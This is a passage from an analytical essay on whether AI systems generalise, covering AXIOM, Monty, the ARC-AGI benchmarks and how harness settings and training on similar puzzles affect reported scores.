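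He is right that these systems use symbols. But if a language model with a Python interpreter counts as a hybrid, then most leading systems are hybrids, and the label is little help in deciding what to build next. It is harder to decide whether people should design the symbolic part or let the model write it. Adding symbols also doesn't guarantee good results on unfamiliar problems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* reported that, as of February 2026, systems that combined neural networks and symbols, like purely neural systems, typically did two to three times worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1.

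### Active inference

The neuroscientist Karl Friston argues that a brain constantly predicts what it will sense and then reduces its errors, either by improving its model of the world or by acting. In his theory, free energy measures how badly the model explains what the brain senses. An active inference agent chooses between plans by comparing their expected free energy. Supporters expect these agents to be general because perception, learning and action all follow from the same principle, so a new task shouldn't need a new algorithm.

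AXIOM, an agent from the company VERSES, chooses the plan π with the lowest value of

G(π) = −Σ E[ log p(r | O, π) + D( q(α | O, π) ‖ q(α) ) ],

where the sum runs over future time steps and E is an average over the outcomes that the agent predicts. O stands for the predicted objects on the screen and r for the reward. The first term is high when the plan should lead to rewards that the agent prefers. The second term is the information gain. It measures how far the agent's beliefs about the game, q(α), would move if it followed the plan.

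Suppose a familiar plan has an 80% chance of the preferred reward and an information gain of only 0.05. Its G is −(log 0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.17. A new plan has only a 50% chance of the reward but an information gain of 0.7, so its G is about −0.01. The agent tries the new plan because its G is lower. Once the agent has learned what the new plan does, the information gain might drop to 0.1, which would raise the plan's G to 0.59 and send the agent back to the familiar plan. The agent therefore explores while there is something to learn, without needing a separate rule for exploration.

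### AXIOM's ten games

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues (2025), in *AXIOM*, point out that most active inference agents have been small and hand-built for one task. AXIOM starts instead with a few general assumptions, mainly that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and interact only occasionally.

It has four models, none of which is a neural network. One groups pixels into objects by color and position. Another sorts the objects into types by color and shape. A third stores simple motions, such as falling or sliding, that can apply to any object. The last predicts the next motion and reward, given the agent's action and the nearest other object.

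AXIOM learns one frame at a time. When none of a model's components explains a new frame well, AXIOM adds another. For example, it might store one component for losing a point when a ball hits the bottom left of the screen, and another for losing a point when a ball hits the bottom right. Every 500 frames, it tries to merge components that make similar predictions. After merging these two, AXIOM can predict that it will lose a point wherever a ball hits the bottom, even where it has never seen one land.

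Heins and colleagues tested AXIOM on ten simple games they had made with the help of a language model. They compared it with BBF, which learns by trial and error without a world model, and DreamerV3, a predecessor of the Minecraft agent Dreamer 4. Each agent had 10,000 steps to learn each game. The table gives total reward, averaged over ten runs.

| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
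| Aviate | −90 | −90 | −114 |
| Bounce | 27 | −1 | 14 |
| Cross | −68 | −48 | −27 |
| Drive | −49 | −37 | −45 |
| Explode | 180 | 101 | 35 |
| Fruits | 182 | 86 | 60 |
| Gold | 190 | −26 | −21 |
| Hunt | 206 | 4 | 6 |
| Impact | 189 | 122 | 168 |
| Jump | −55 | −96 | −55 |

AXIOM had the best average on six games, tied for the best on two and came last on Cross and Drive, so Heins and colleagues overstate its results when they describe it as better or on par in every game. Still, AXIOM's lead on Gold and Hunt is very large, and it used at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 420 million for DreamerV3.

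Active inference, the principle that is supposed to make the design general, seems to matter less to AXIOM's performance than the assumptions about objects and the merging of similar events. When the researchers removed information gain from the formula, the average score rose on eight of the ten games, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. The researchers explain that rewarding information gain can attract the agent to situations that are informative but carry penalties. Removing the merging step did much more harm on some games, cutting the score from 190 to 45 on Gold and from 206 to 48 on Hunt.

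AXIOM also handled changes in appearance fairly well. When the researchers changed the objects' shapes halfway through a game, it still recognized them. When they changed the colors, it created new object types and had to relearn how the objects behave, so its performance dipped and then recovered. LeWorldModel's color tests didn't allow relearning, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

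The games suit AXIOM's assumptions very well because their objects are plain, single-colored shapes that move smoothly and rarely interact. Heins and colleagues acknowledge that they built these assumptions in by hand, and they left Atari and Minecraft for future work. The public evidence for AXIOM still comes mainly from games its makers designed.

### How Monty recognizes a mug

The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, repeats one basic circuit called the cortical column. The areas for sight, touch and language look much alike, so the brain researcher Jeff Hawkins concluded that they all work in much the same way. If he is right, engineers need to understand only one column and connect many copies of it. This is why the Thousand Brains Project expects its design to be general.

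In Hawkins's theory, each column learns models of whole objects through movement. It records what a fingertip or a patch of the eye senses at each place in a reference frame, a coordinate system fixed to the object. He thinks people represent abstract ideas such as mathematics in the same way, which is the most speculative part of the theory.

Monty, the project's software, is named after Mountcastle. In Monty, the counterpart to a column is a learning module, which stores an object as a set of points. Each point includes a location, the orientation of the surface there, and features such as color and curvature. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) explains that all parts of Monty exchange messages in one format, so a developer can add a new kind of sensor without changing the learning modules.

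The sensor might detect a small patch of curved wall that could belong to a mug or a soup can. The learning module keeps many hypotheses, each specifying an object, its rotation and the sensor's position on it. The sensor then moves 4 cm to the right. If the object is a mug in a certain position, the sensor should now be at the handle, and if it is a can, the sensor should find more wall. Finding a handle raises the evidence for the mug and lowers it for the can. An unexpected surface shape can count against a hypothesis, but an unexpected color can't, because Monty's designers wanted the system to rely on shape.

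Monty can line up its two best hypotheses, find the point where they differ most and look there instead of moving at random. In this case, it would check for the handle.

Several modules can reach an answer faster by voting. For example, one sensor might be on the rim of the mug and another 8 cm below it. The rim sensor's module calculates where on the mug the lower sensor should be if the module's hypothesis is right, and sends that location as its vote. The lower sensor's module adds evidence only to hypotheses that fit the vote. Two modules therefore don't reinforce each other if their hypotheses both identify a mug but place it differently.

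### Monty's test results

In *Thousand-Brains Systems*, Leadholm, Clay and colleagues (2025) tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, including a mug, a fork and a cracker box. During training, Monty examined each object in 14 rotations and received its correct name and orientation.

| Test condition | Correct object | Median error in rotation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar rotations | 98.6% | 0° |
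| With sensor noise | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new rotations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The result in the last row is impressive, since color is often a useful clue and Monty had never seen these objects in blue. But Monty's designers had built it to prioritize shape over color, so it didn't have to learn to do so.

Monty also needed little data. After one view of each object, it recognized about half the objects from new angles, while a vision transformer (an image-recognition network) trained from scratch recognized about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%, though its rotation estimates were off by an average of 46 degrees. A vision transformer already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but was much worse at judging their rotation. To keep the data equal, the researchers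 did not train the networks on altered copies of the images, a standard technique that might have improved their results.

The researchers estimate that training Monty took 528 million times fewer calculations than training the network that matched it at naming objects. Nearly all of that gap comes from the network's earlier training on 14 million images in over 21,000 categories. Developers can reuse a network trained this way for many purposes, so the figure greatly exaggerates the difference for anyone who already has one. Even so, Monty took far fewer calculations to train than the network that started from scratch, and it was more accurate with few views.

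The household objects come from a public collection that other researchers made for robotics, so this test is somewhat more independent than the one using AXIOM's games. The project's own researchers still chose the task, the simulator and the comparison. They presented every object alone and motionless, and Monty did not have to manipulate anything. According to the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12 - The Legend of Monty* (2025), its later work has included real-world tests, a robot hackathon and ultrasound.

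In May 2026, *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* pointed out that Monty tracks movement but doesn't encode the order in which it senses features. A sensor that moves from a smooth area over a curve to an edge gathers the same evidence as one that moves the other way. This does little harm with a mug, because its shape is the same in either direction, but it would matter much more for a melody or a sentence.

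### Whether these designs would scale

Sutton made the best-known objection to this kind of work in a 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that building researchers' ideas about how people think into a system helps at first, but that general methods that take advantage of more computing power work better in the long run. His examples included chess, Go and speech recognition. Soar's impasses, AXIOM's objects and Monty's reference frames are ideas of this kind about how people think.

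Some of the results fit his argument, because more data could reduce the advantage of built-in structure. Heins and colleagues found that BBF and DreamerV3 improved with more practice on games where they had learned almost nothing after 10,000 steps. Pretraining also let the vision transformer catch up with Monty at naming objects.

A head start is still valuable where data stays scarce. A robot new to a house can't collect millions of examples of what's in it before starting work. Pretraining helps here too, but the robot will still find unfamiliar objects and arrangements, and it should learn them after seeing them a few times.

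The Thousand Brains Project also plans to scale its system, Monty, by adding more modules, as evolution may have done with columns. So far this has made Monty faster but not more capable. When Leadholm and colleagues added learning modules, Monty recognized objects in fewer steps but with about the same accuracy. At the Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12 - Meet Monty 2026* (2025), an audience member asked what the largest scale of Monty's training had been and why anyone should be confident that it would scale well. The computation needed for recognition currently grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows, so 10,000 objects would take about 130 times as much as 77. Leadholm and colleagues expect to reduce this by merging models and reusing their parts.

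Soar has reacted in real time with tens of millions of items in its memories. But those memories have to be filled with useful knowledge, and Laird finds his agents weakest here.

Marcus can rightly reply that computing power alone does not explain the success of the most successful large models, because they also gained from symbolic tools such as a Python interpreter. But an interpreter is general-purpose software that is not based on any theory of how people think, so its success is better evidence for combining networks with symbols than for copying the mind.

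## Can current systems solve puzzles they have never seen?

The developers of AXIOM and Monty tested their systems on tasks they chose themselves. The ARC Prize Foundation instead writes tests for other people's systems and keeps most of the problems secret. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games that come without instructions. When the Foundation released it in March 2026, every general-purpose model it tried scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup and usually needed fewer moves than people. So current systems can solve at least some kinds of puzzle they have never seen. It is much less clear how much of this success comes from adapting to something new and how much comes from practice on similar puzzles.

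### How models outgrew the grid puzzles

ARC-AGI-1, the first set of colored-grid puzzles, remained hard for language models for about five years. Companies trained larger models on more text, but the models kept failing puzzles that a person can solve in about 30 seconds. Models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the Foundation's technical report on its newest test.

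Reasoning models did far better. In December 2024, a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on hidden tasks within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. OpenAI had trained this version on the test's public training tasks, which are meant for that purpose, but this makes the score weaker evidence about unfamiliar kinds of problems. OpenAI later confirmed that it released a different version of o3 to the public.

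ARC-AGI-2 lasted little more than a year. The Foundation had tested its tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure that humans could solve them all, but this did not mean that a typical person could. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, puts the human baseline at around 50%. On some tasks, only two to five of nine people found the intended answer. Some of these failures may be due to ambiguous puzzles. A few tasks have more than one reasonable answer, which is partly why the Foundation allows two guesses. The same post reports that GPT-5.2 reached 52.9% at a cost of $1.90 per task.

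Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol had passed 90% on both grid tests by July 2026. Claude Opus 5 then scored 97.5% on the first and 90.4% on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

By then the Foundation suspected that models had been trained on similar puzzles. A model receives an ARC grid as rows of digits, each standing for a color. The Foundation's instructions to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think did not mention ARC or explain the digits, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors that ARC assigns to those numbers. The model most likely learned this code from ARC puzzles or discussions of them in its training data.

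This doesn't show that Gemini had seen any hidden task, because the color code is public. But the hidden tasks resembled the public ones, so a company could have prepared its model for them with millions of artificial puzzles. The Foundation believes something like this happened with leading models, though perhaps not deliberately. It concluded that hiding the test problems is no longer enough, and that they also have to differ from everything the test's designers have published.

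### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, which the Foundation calls environments. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing on the screen changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

In one public game, cd82, one key rotates a bucket and another dips it in paint, and the player has to reproduce a small picture shown in the top left corner. The game comes with no instructions, so the player has to press keys to see what they do, work out how the bucket and the paint interact, guess that the picture is the goal, and then plan a series of moves. The Foundation calls these four parts exploration, modeling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. The grid puzzles mainly tested modeling, since they supplied the examples and made the goal clear.

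Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new rules. As with the grid puzzles, the designers tried to rely only on core knowledge, which here includes the idea that things can fall or bounce. They left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things like keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

The designers also had a rough test of whether two games were different enough. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solution programs combined, the games were probably too similar. For example, two games that each took a 100-line program to solve would fail the test if a single 100-line program could solve both. To rule out lucky wins, the designers rejected levels that random moves would solve more than once in 10,000 tries, though they were more lenient with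 introductory levels. Random play wins the first level of the game ls20 about once in 355 tries.

The Foundation published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models over the internet, and it keeps the last 55 for its contest. The rules of the hidden games are supposed to have little in common with those of the public games, so a strategy written for the public games should not help much.

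The Foundation's documents conflict on which games are harder. The technical report describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. With the official software, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. This fits the technical report better, but one model's scores aren't enough to establish which document is right.

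### What people can do

The Foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a center in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants had one attempt at each game. They were prompted to wrap up after 20 minutes and had to stop at 30. About ten people tried each game, and the Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

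The ARC Prize Foundation describes the ARC-AGI-3 games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that some people solved each one. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. Across all 25 games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts (42%).

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from recordings of human testers that the average tester scored 48% on the benchmark's public games. The recordings don't support Alberto's claim that humans reliably score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3.

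People could probably do better if they had a stronger reason to persist. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, less than the 8.1 minutes of a typical successful one and far below the time limit. With only $5 at stake per game, it often made sense to give up on a hard game and try another.

### How the scoring works

The score depends both on how many levels a player finishes and on how many moves this takes. Only moves that act on the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by their number of moves and takes the one in the middle as the baseline (or the slower of the middle two). The level score is

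(baseline moves / AI moves)²,

up to a maximum of 1.15. The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2 and so on.

Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 moves. An AI finishes the first four in 10, 12, 20 and 40 moves and fails the fifth.

| Level | AI's moves | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
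| 2 | 12 | 0.69 | 2 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 0.06 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | not finished | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 15 | 3.39 |

The game score is 3.39 / 15, or about 23%. An AI that fails the fifth level can't score more than 10 / 15, or 67%, however well it plays the others. In this case, slow play on levels 2 to 4 lowered its score by another 44 percentage points. The overall result is the average of all the game scores.

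Squaring the ratio makes it hard to score well by trying everything. Dries Smit of Tufa Labs won a preview contest in the summer of 2025 with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen. His program then explored as widely as it could to find a solution. Commercial models are also limited to five times the human number of moves per level, mainly to save money. The limit has little effect on scores, since a level that takes 50 moves instead of a human's 10 earns only 4%.

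When the test launched in March, the baseline was the second-best player and no level could earn more than 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. Under those rules, the AI in the example would have scored about 14% instead of 23% if the second-best player had taken 8 moves on each level. The Foundation changed the baseline in April because a lucky early choice by one player could set an unreasonable standard. It also raised the maximum for each level to 115%, so that a player who beats the baseline on most levels can make up for one poor level. The technical report's formula applies the limit before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132%, but the current rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* limit it to 115%.

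The new rules raised scores by only about half a point, and they don't explain all the differences between the scores published at launch and those in the April report. Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, but GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%, even though the new rules can't lower a model's score for the same play. Every model scored below 1% in both versions.

### What the models got wrong in May

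GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at why they failed. The Foundation's staff wrote down the right strategy for each public game, used coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 recorded games, and then checked the findings by hand.

The most common error was identifying what an action did but not how it helped solve the puzzle. In the painting game, Opus identified by its fourth step that one key rotated the bucket, and by its sixth that another poured or dipped paint. It never inferred that it should point the bucket the right way and then dip it to copy the picture.

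The models also mistook new games for old ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game about key combinations, as possibly Breakout and looked for a paddle and a ball. A slight visual resemblance led it to waste its moves on the wrong rules, though knowledge of other games can be useful.

Winning a level could even reinforce a mistake about the rules. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

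Opus tended to settle on a theory too early, while GPT-5.5 proposed more possibilities, often including the right one, but didn't act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect and then proposed Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* predicted that these findings would strengthen critics who regard language models as pattern matchers without real understanding. That was a reasonable reading in May, but the test software may have caused some of the errors. It discarded GPT-5.5's private reasoning after each move, so the model may have kept reopening questions because it no longer had its earlier answers. For its analysis, the Foundation ran GPT-5.5 in a special mode that drew out fuller explanations, so it is hard to tell how much the lost reasoning mattered. Lost reasoning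 is a less convincing explanation for the errors of Opus, which kept its wrong theories for many moves.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly from July onward. The table covers the semi-private games. The "Standard" column gives results with the Foundation's own minimal software, and the "Provider Adapter" column gives results with software that uses the AI company's features for managing memory.

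| Model | When reported (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The last three rows come from Faisal. Other reports give a different figure for Fable 5.2, including Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, which put it at 79% in November. Both figures could be correct, since ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots a model separately at each level of reasoning effort. Either one would put Fable 5.2 ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra in the standard setup.

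A difference of two points wouldn't mean much, because the Foundation's policy is to run each test once instead of averaging several runs. There are also only 55 semi-private games, so a single game is worth up to 1.8 points.

### What a model may remember between moves

The software around a model, called the harness, can matter as much as the model in games that may take hundreds of moves. OpenAI raised this issue on July 29, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Its researchers found that the official harness gave the model its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so the model had to work out the game again at every move.

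The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most 42 screens. One level of the public game vc33 takes people about 50 moves, so a model could easily lose the record of how a level began before finishing it.

OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, called compaction, summarizes older material instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and Sol wrote about a sixth as much. OpenAI's researchers added no strategies for the games.

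The Foundation had a good reason to distrust harnesses. A team at Duke University had built one after studying a few public games. With it, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness contained a strategy that suited only some games, so the high score partly reflected the team's ingenuity. In March, the Foundation argued that a truly general system should not need people to prepare it for each new kind of task.

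Chollet accepted that OpenAI's settings were different. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the test or containing knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that any customer can use. He granted that different settings could make comparisons between companies uneven, but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs are clear.

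The Foundation now reports results from both the standard harness and the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves private reasoning in a form the Foundation can't read and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize published these results for Astra in September (the costs are rounded).

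| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The amount of reasoning hardly affects Astra's results with the adapter but affects them greatly in the standard harness, where Astra oddly did twice as well with no private reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off does more of its thinking in its visible reply, where the harness can preserve it. In both setups, more reasoning usually lowered the cost of the whole test, perhaps because Astra needed fewer moves.

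Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness. She also corrects a widespread comparison, repeated in her own publication, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%. The first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol's 7.8%.

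Her headline is overstated, though. Astra scored eight times as high as Sol in the standard harness, so the model had improved greatly. Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games when it kept its reasoning and used compaction, while Astra came close to 100% with similar features. The adapter let Astra use abilities that Sol mostly lacked.

The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models, and it tests whether a model can decide for itself what will be worth remembering. The adapter is closer to how people use these models, and arguably to how the human testers played, since they could remember their earlier thoughts from move to move. A person who had to rely on brief notes would also play badly. The adapter score therefore seems more relevant for judging whether an AI system can learn a new game.

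### How Astra played

With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level. The benchmark's designers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out the rules of a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

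The human baseline is demanding on the hardest levels because it includes only people who finished the level, and in some games only two people did. In that respect, Astra did better than the comparison with a "median" player suggests.

In other respects the comparison favors Astra. It could take unlimited time before each move, while the human testers had half an hour at most and little reason to save moves. The Foundation paid its testers about $13 per attempted game, not counting bonuses, while Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 per game.

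Astra kept notes on each game in a shorthand it developed for that game, partway between algebra and computer code. In s5i5, a game with parts that grow and shrink, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colors of two parts. It also listed the screen position of the button for each operation. In another game it recorded its location, which way it was facing and that it wasn't carrying anything.

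Such notes are a compact model of the game because they include its parts, its rules and the current situation. Opus 5 had done something similar in July. According to The Decoder, it translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which the Foundation had not seen a model do before. In May, GPT-5.5 had identified a mirror effect but failed to use it.

The Foundation also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could write and run code. For tu93, a maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find paths. It then added one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and one to compare its predictions with what happened on the screen. Nvidia's researchers designed similar program-writing agents by hand, but Astra decided for itself which programs to build. The human testers had no such tools, so these games provide a weaker comparison between Astra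 and people.

### Adaptation or practice?

The simplest reading of these results is that Astra can adapt to new problems. Nobody told it the rules or goals of the semi-private games, which were supposed to differ from the published ones, and it learned them from less experience than people needed. In March, the Foundation had said that an AI would beat ARC-AGI-3 by matching human efficiency, on average, across private games it had never seen. Astra did this on the semi-private half of those games. OpenAI's models have also done well at some commercial games. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ended, though it is the sequel to a well-known game.

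A more skeptical reading is that AI companies trained their models on thousands of games like these. In February, Chollet had predicted in a post, which appears in a Hacker News discussion, that scores would "go up fast" if large companies targeted the test. He expected models to master it in about a year, and they did so about six months after its release.

The best evidence that training on similar games raises ARC-AGI-3 scores concerns Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the test's format became public. On Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 scored 43.4, about the same as Kimi K3 and Fable 5. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of one Witness game with common rules before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on another that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning considers this pattern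 consistent with training on similar games, though he can't tell from his test what data Anthropic used.

This is suggestive, but the newer model may have done worse in that one game by chance. The Foundation credited Opus 5's gains to better logical reasoning. There is no comparable evidence about Astra, and outsiders don't know which games OpenAI used in training.

The scoring can't settle the question either. Chollet's formula counts both experience and built-in knowledge against a system, but the number of moves measures only the experience gained in the game being tested. A model that had practiced on a million puzzle games might need very few moves in the next one, just as AdA adapted quickly after years of simulated play. The model's excellent score would then owe much to what it already knew.

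The Foundation makes AI companies agree not to keep any data from the semi-private games, and it compares scores on the public and semi-private games for signs that the semi-private ones have leaked. These measures could help catch a model that had seen the test itself, but they would not reveal practice on many similar games, which could raise both scores together.

Specialized systems can also score well on these tests. Cognizant's small network solved 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but could do nothing else. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a system it had built for these games, scoring 72.56%, higher than Astra's score in the standard harness. Tufa's and Astra's scores come from different games and rules, but they suggest that a high score doesn't require a model with Astra's breadth.

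Even if Astra had no special practice, the games are a narrow kind of problem. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. The player chooses from a handful of actions or clicks a visible cell, and the game waits for each move. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. It described Astra's result as meaningful progress toward generalization but did not claim that Astra is AGI.

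These readings are compatible. It seems most likely that practice on many small games taught Astra habits that help in all of them, such as testing each control, writing down rules and checking predictions. Astra would then be adapting to each new game, but only because the games have a lot in common. Its ability would be real and fairly broad, since ARC-AGI-3's designers worked hard to make the games differ, but the test can't show how far the ability extends.

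A better experiment would test several generations of models on new kinds of puzzle, in formats their designers had never published, before any company could prepare. If Astra's lead over Sol were as large on these puzzles as on ARC-AGI-3, practice on similar games would be a much less plausible explanation for that lead. Ning's results for Opus 5 are a small step in this direction.

### What ARC-AGI-4 should add

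The Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, according to Faisal. The test is meant to measure what the organizers call the invention gap, using tasks that require a system to come up with new ideas instead of just applying known ones. In September, the Foundation was also considering how to test whether an AI can improve itself.

Invention will be harder to score than the tasks in earlier tests. The author of a grid puzzle already knows the answer, and a program can detect when a game has been won. If the designers of ARC-AGI-4 already know the invention they are looking for, a model may have learned it from the same sources. Otherwise, they need a way to judge whether an unexpected idea is both new and good. They could set a goal that a program can measure, such as reducing a simulated machine's energy use, and leave the method open.

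They will also need a new way to compare AI with people. Ten members of the public could show that a game was solvable in 20 minutes, but most people would not invent much in that time.

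## Does that ability carry over to other unfamiliar work?

GPT-6 Astra's skill at small puzzle games may not carry over to other work, most of which is messier. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation proposed an explanation of where reasoning models succeed, which can be tested on other kinds of tasks.

### Knowledge and exact checks

According to *ARC-AGI-3*, reasoning models make automation possible in any field where the pretrained model knows enough and answers can be checked exactly. Chollet and colleagues had made much the same claim in *ARC Prize 2025* in January. Their evidence included a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result at a leading university programming contest.

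Taken literally, the claim says only that the two conditions are enough. But the Foundation also concludes that models' reasoning depends on their knowledge in a way that human reasoning doesn't, and that this is a key reason they fall short of AGI. It therefore seems to believe that models succeed *only* where both conditions hold. The two versions differ in what they predict:

| Knowledge | Exact check | Example | "Any" version | "Only" version |
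| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Mathematics | Success | Success is possible |
| Little | Yes | An unfamiliar game | No prediction | Failure |
| Yes | No | Writing a report | No prediction | Failure |

The mathematical discoveries of October 2026 fit the first row well. The other rows are harder to test because "enough knowledge" is vague. Whenever a model succeeds at an unfamiliar task, a defender of the claim can say its training must have covered the subject. To avoid this, researchers have to judge how familiar a task is before they see the score.

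People also reason better about familiar things, so the difference between them and language models is one of degree. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked students which of four cards they would turn over to check a rule. Almost nobody chose the right cards for a rule about letters and numbers, but about three quarters did for a logically identical rule about who may drink beer.

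### Games made for people

A commercial game that few people play is a good test of the second row. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses a wilderness exploration board game played almost entirely with cards. Epoch AI chose it because models are unlikely to have memorized how to play it well. A model gets the rules, plays the opening part of the game ten times and keeps notes between and during attempts. It has to discover the game's 21 objectives for itself, and its score is the number it completes in the better of its last two attempts.

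When Epoch AI launched the test in July 2026, models hardly improved with practice and still scored far below an expert. After GPT-6 Astra came out in September, frontier models' average scores passed the median human's, and some runs matched the best human players. The human group had only 13 people, recruited through the designers' contacts, but they earned $30 an hour plus up to 50% more for a good score, which gave them more reason to persist than ARC-AGI-3's testers had.

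A model could score well by reading the rules carefully rather than by learning from practice, so Epoch AI also tests models with only two attempts and compares the results. At first, the extra practice didn't improve their results. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with ten attempts than with two in one setup, and other leading models gained two or three. These figures may understate how much models can gain from practice. Outside auditors found that the models' notes filled up with contradictions and irrelevant anecdotes, and Epoch AI decided not to make the models clean them up.

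Astra's first results relied heavily on one card, which let it avoid much of the planning around travel and fatigue. The best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI then removed the card, and Astra's published score comes from the altered game.

This is evidence against the "only" version, unless experience with other card games counts as enough knowledge. If it does, the first condition excludes very few games that people play. A model can also acquire knowledge as it works. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny light-up keyboard into a game console. He couldn't find any public instructions for this. The model read the code of two apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to set its lights and wrote six games that worked on the first try.

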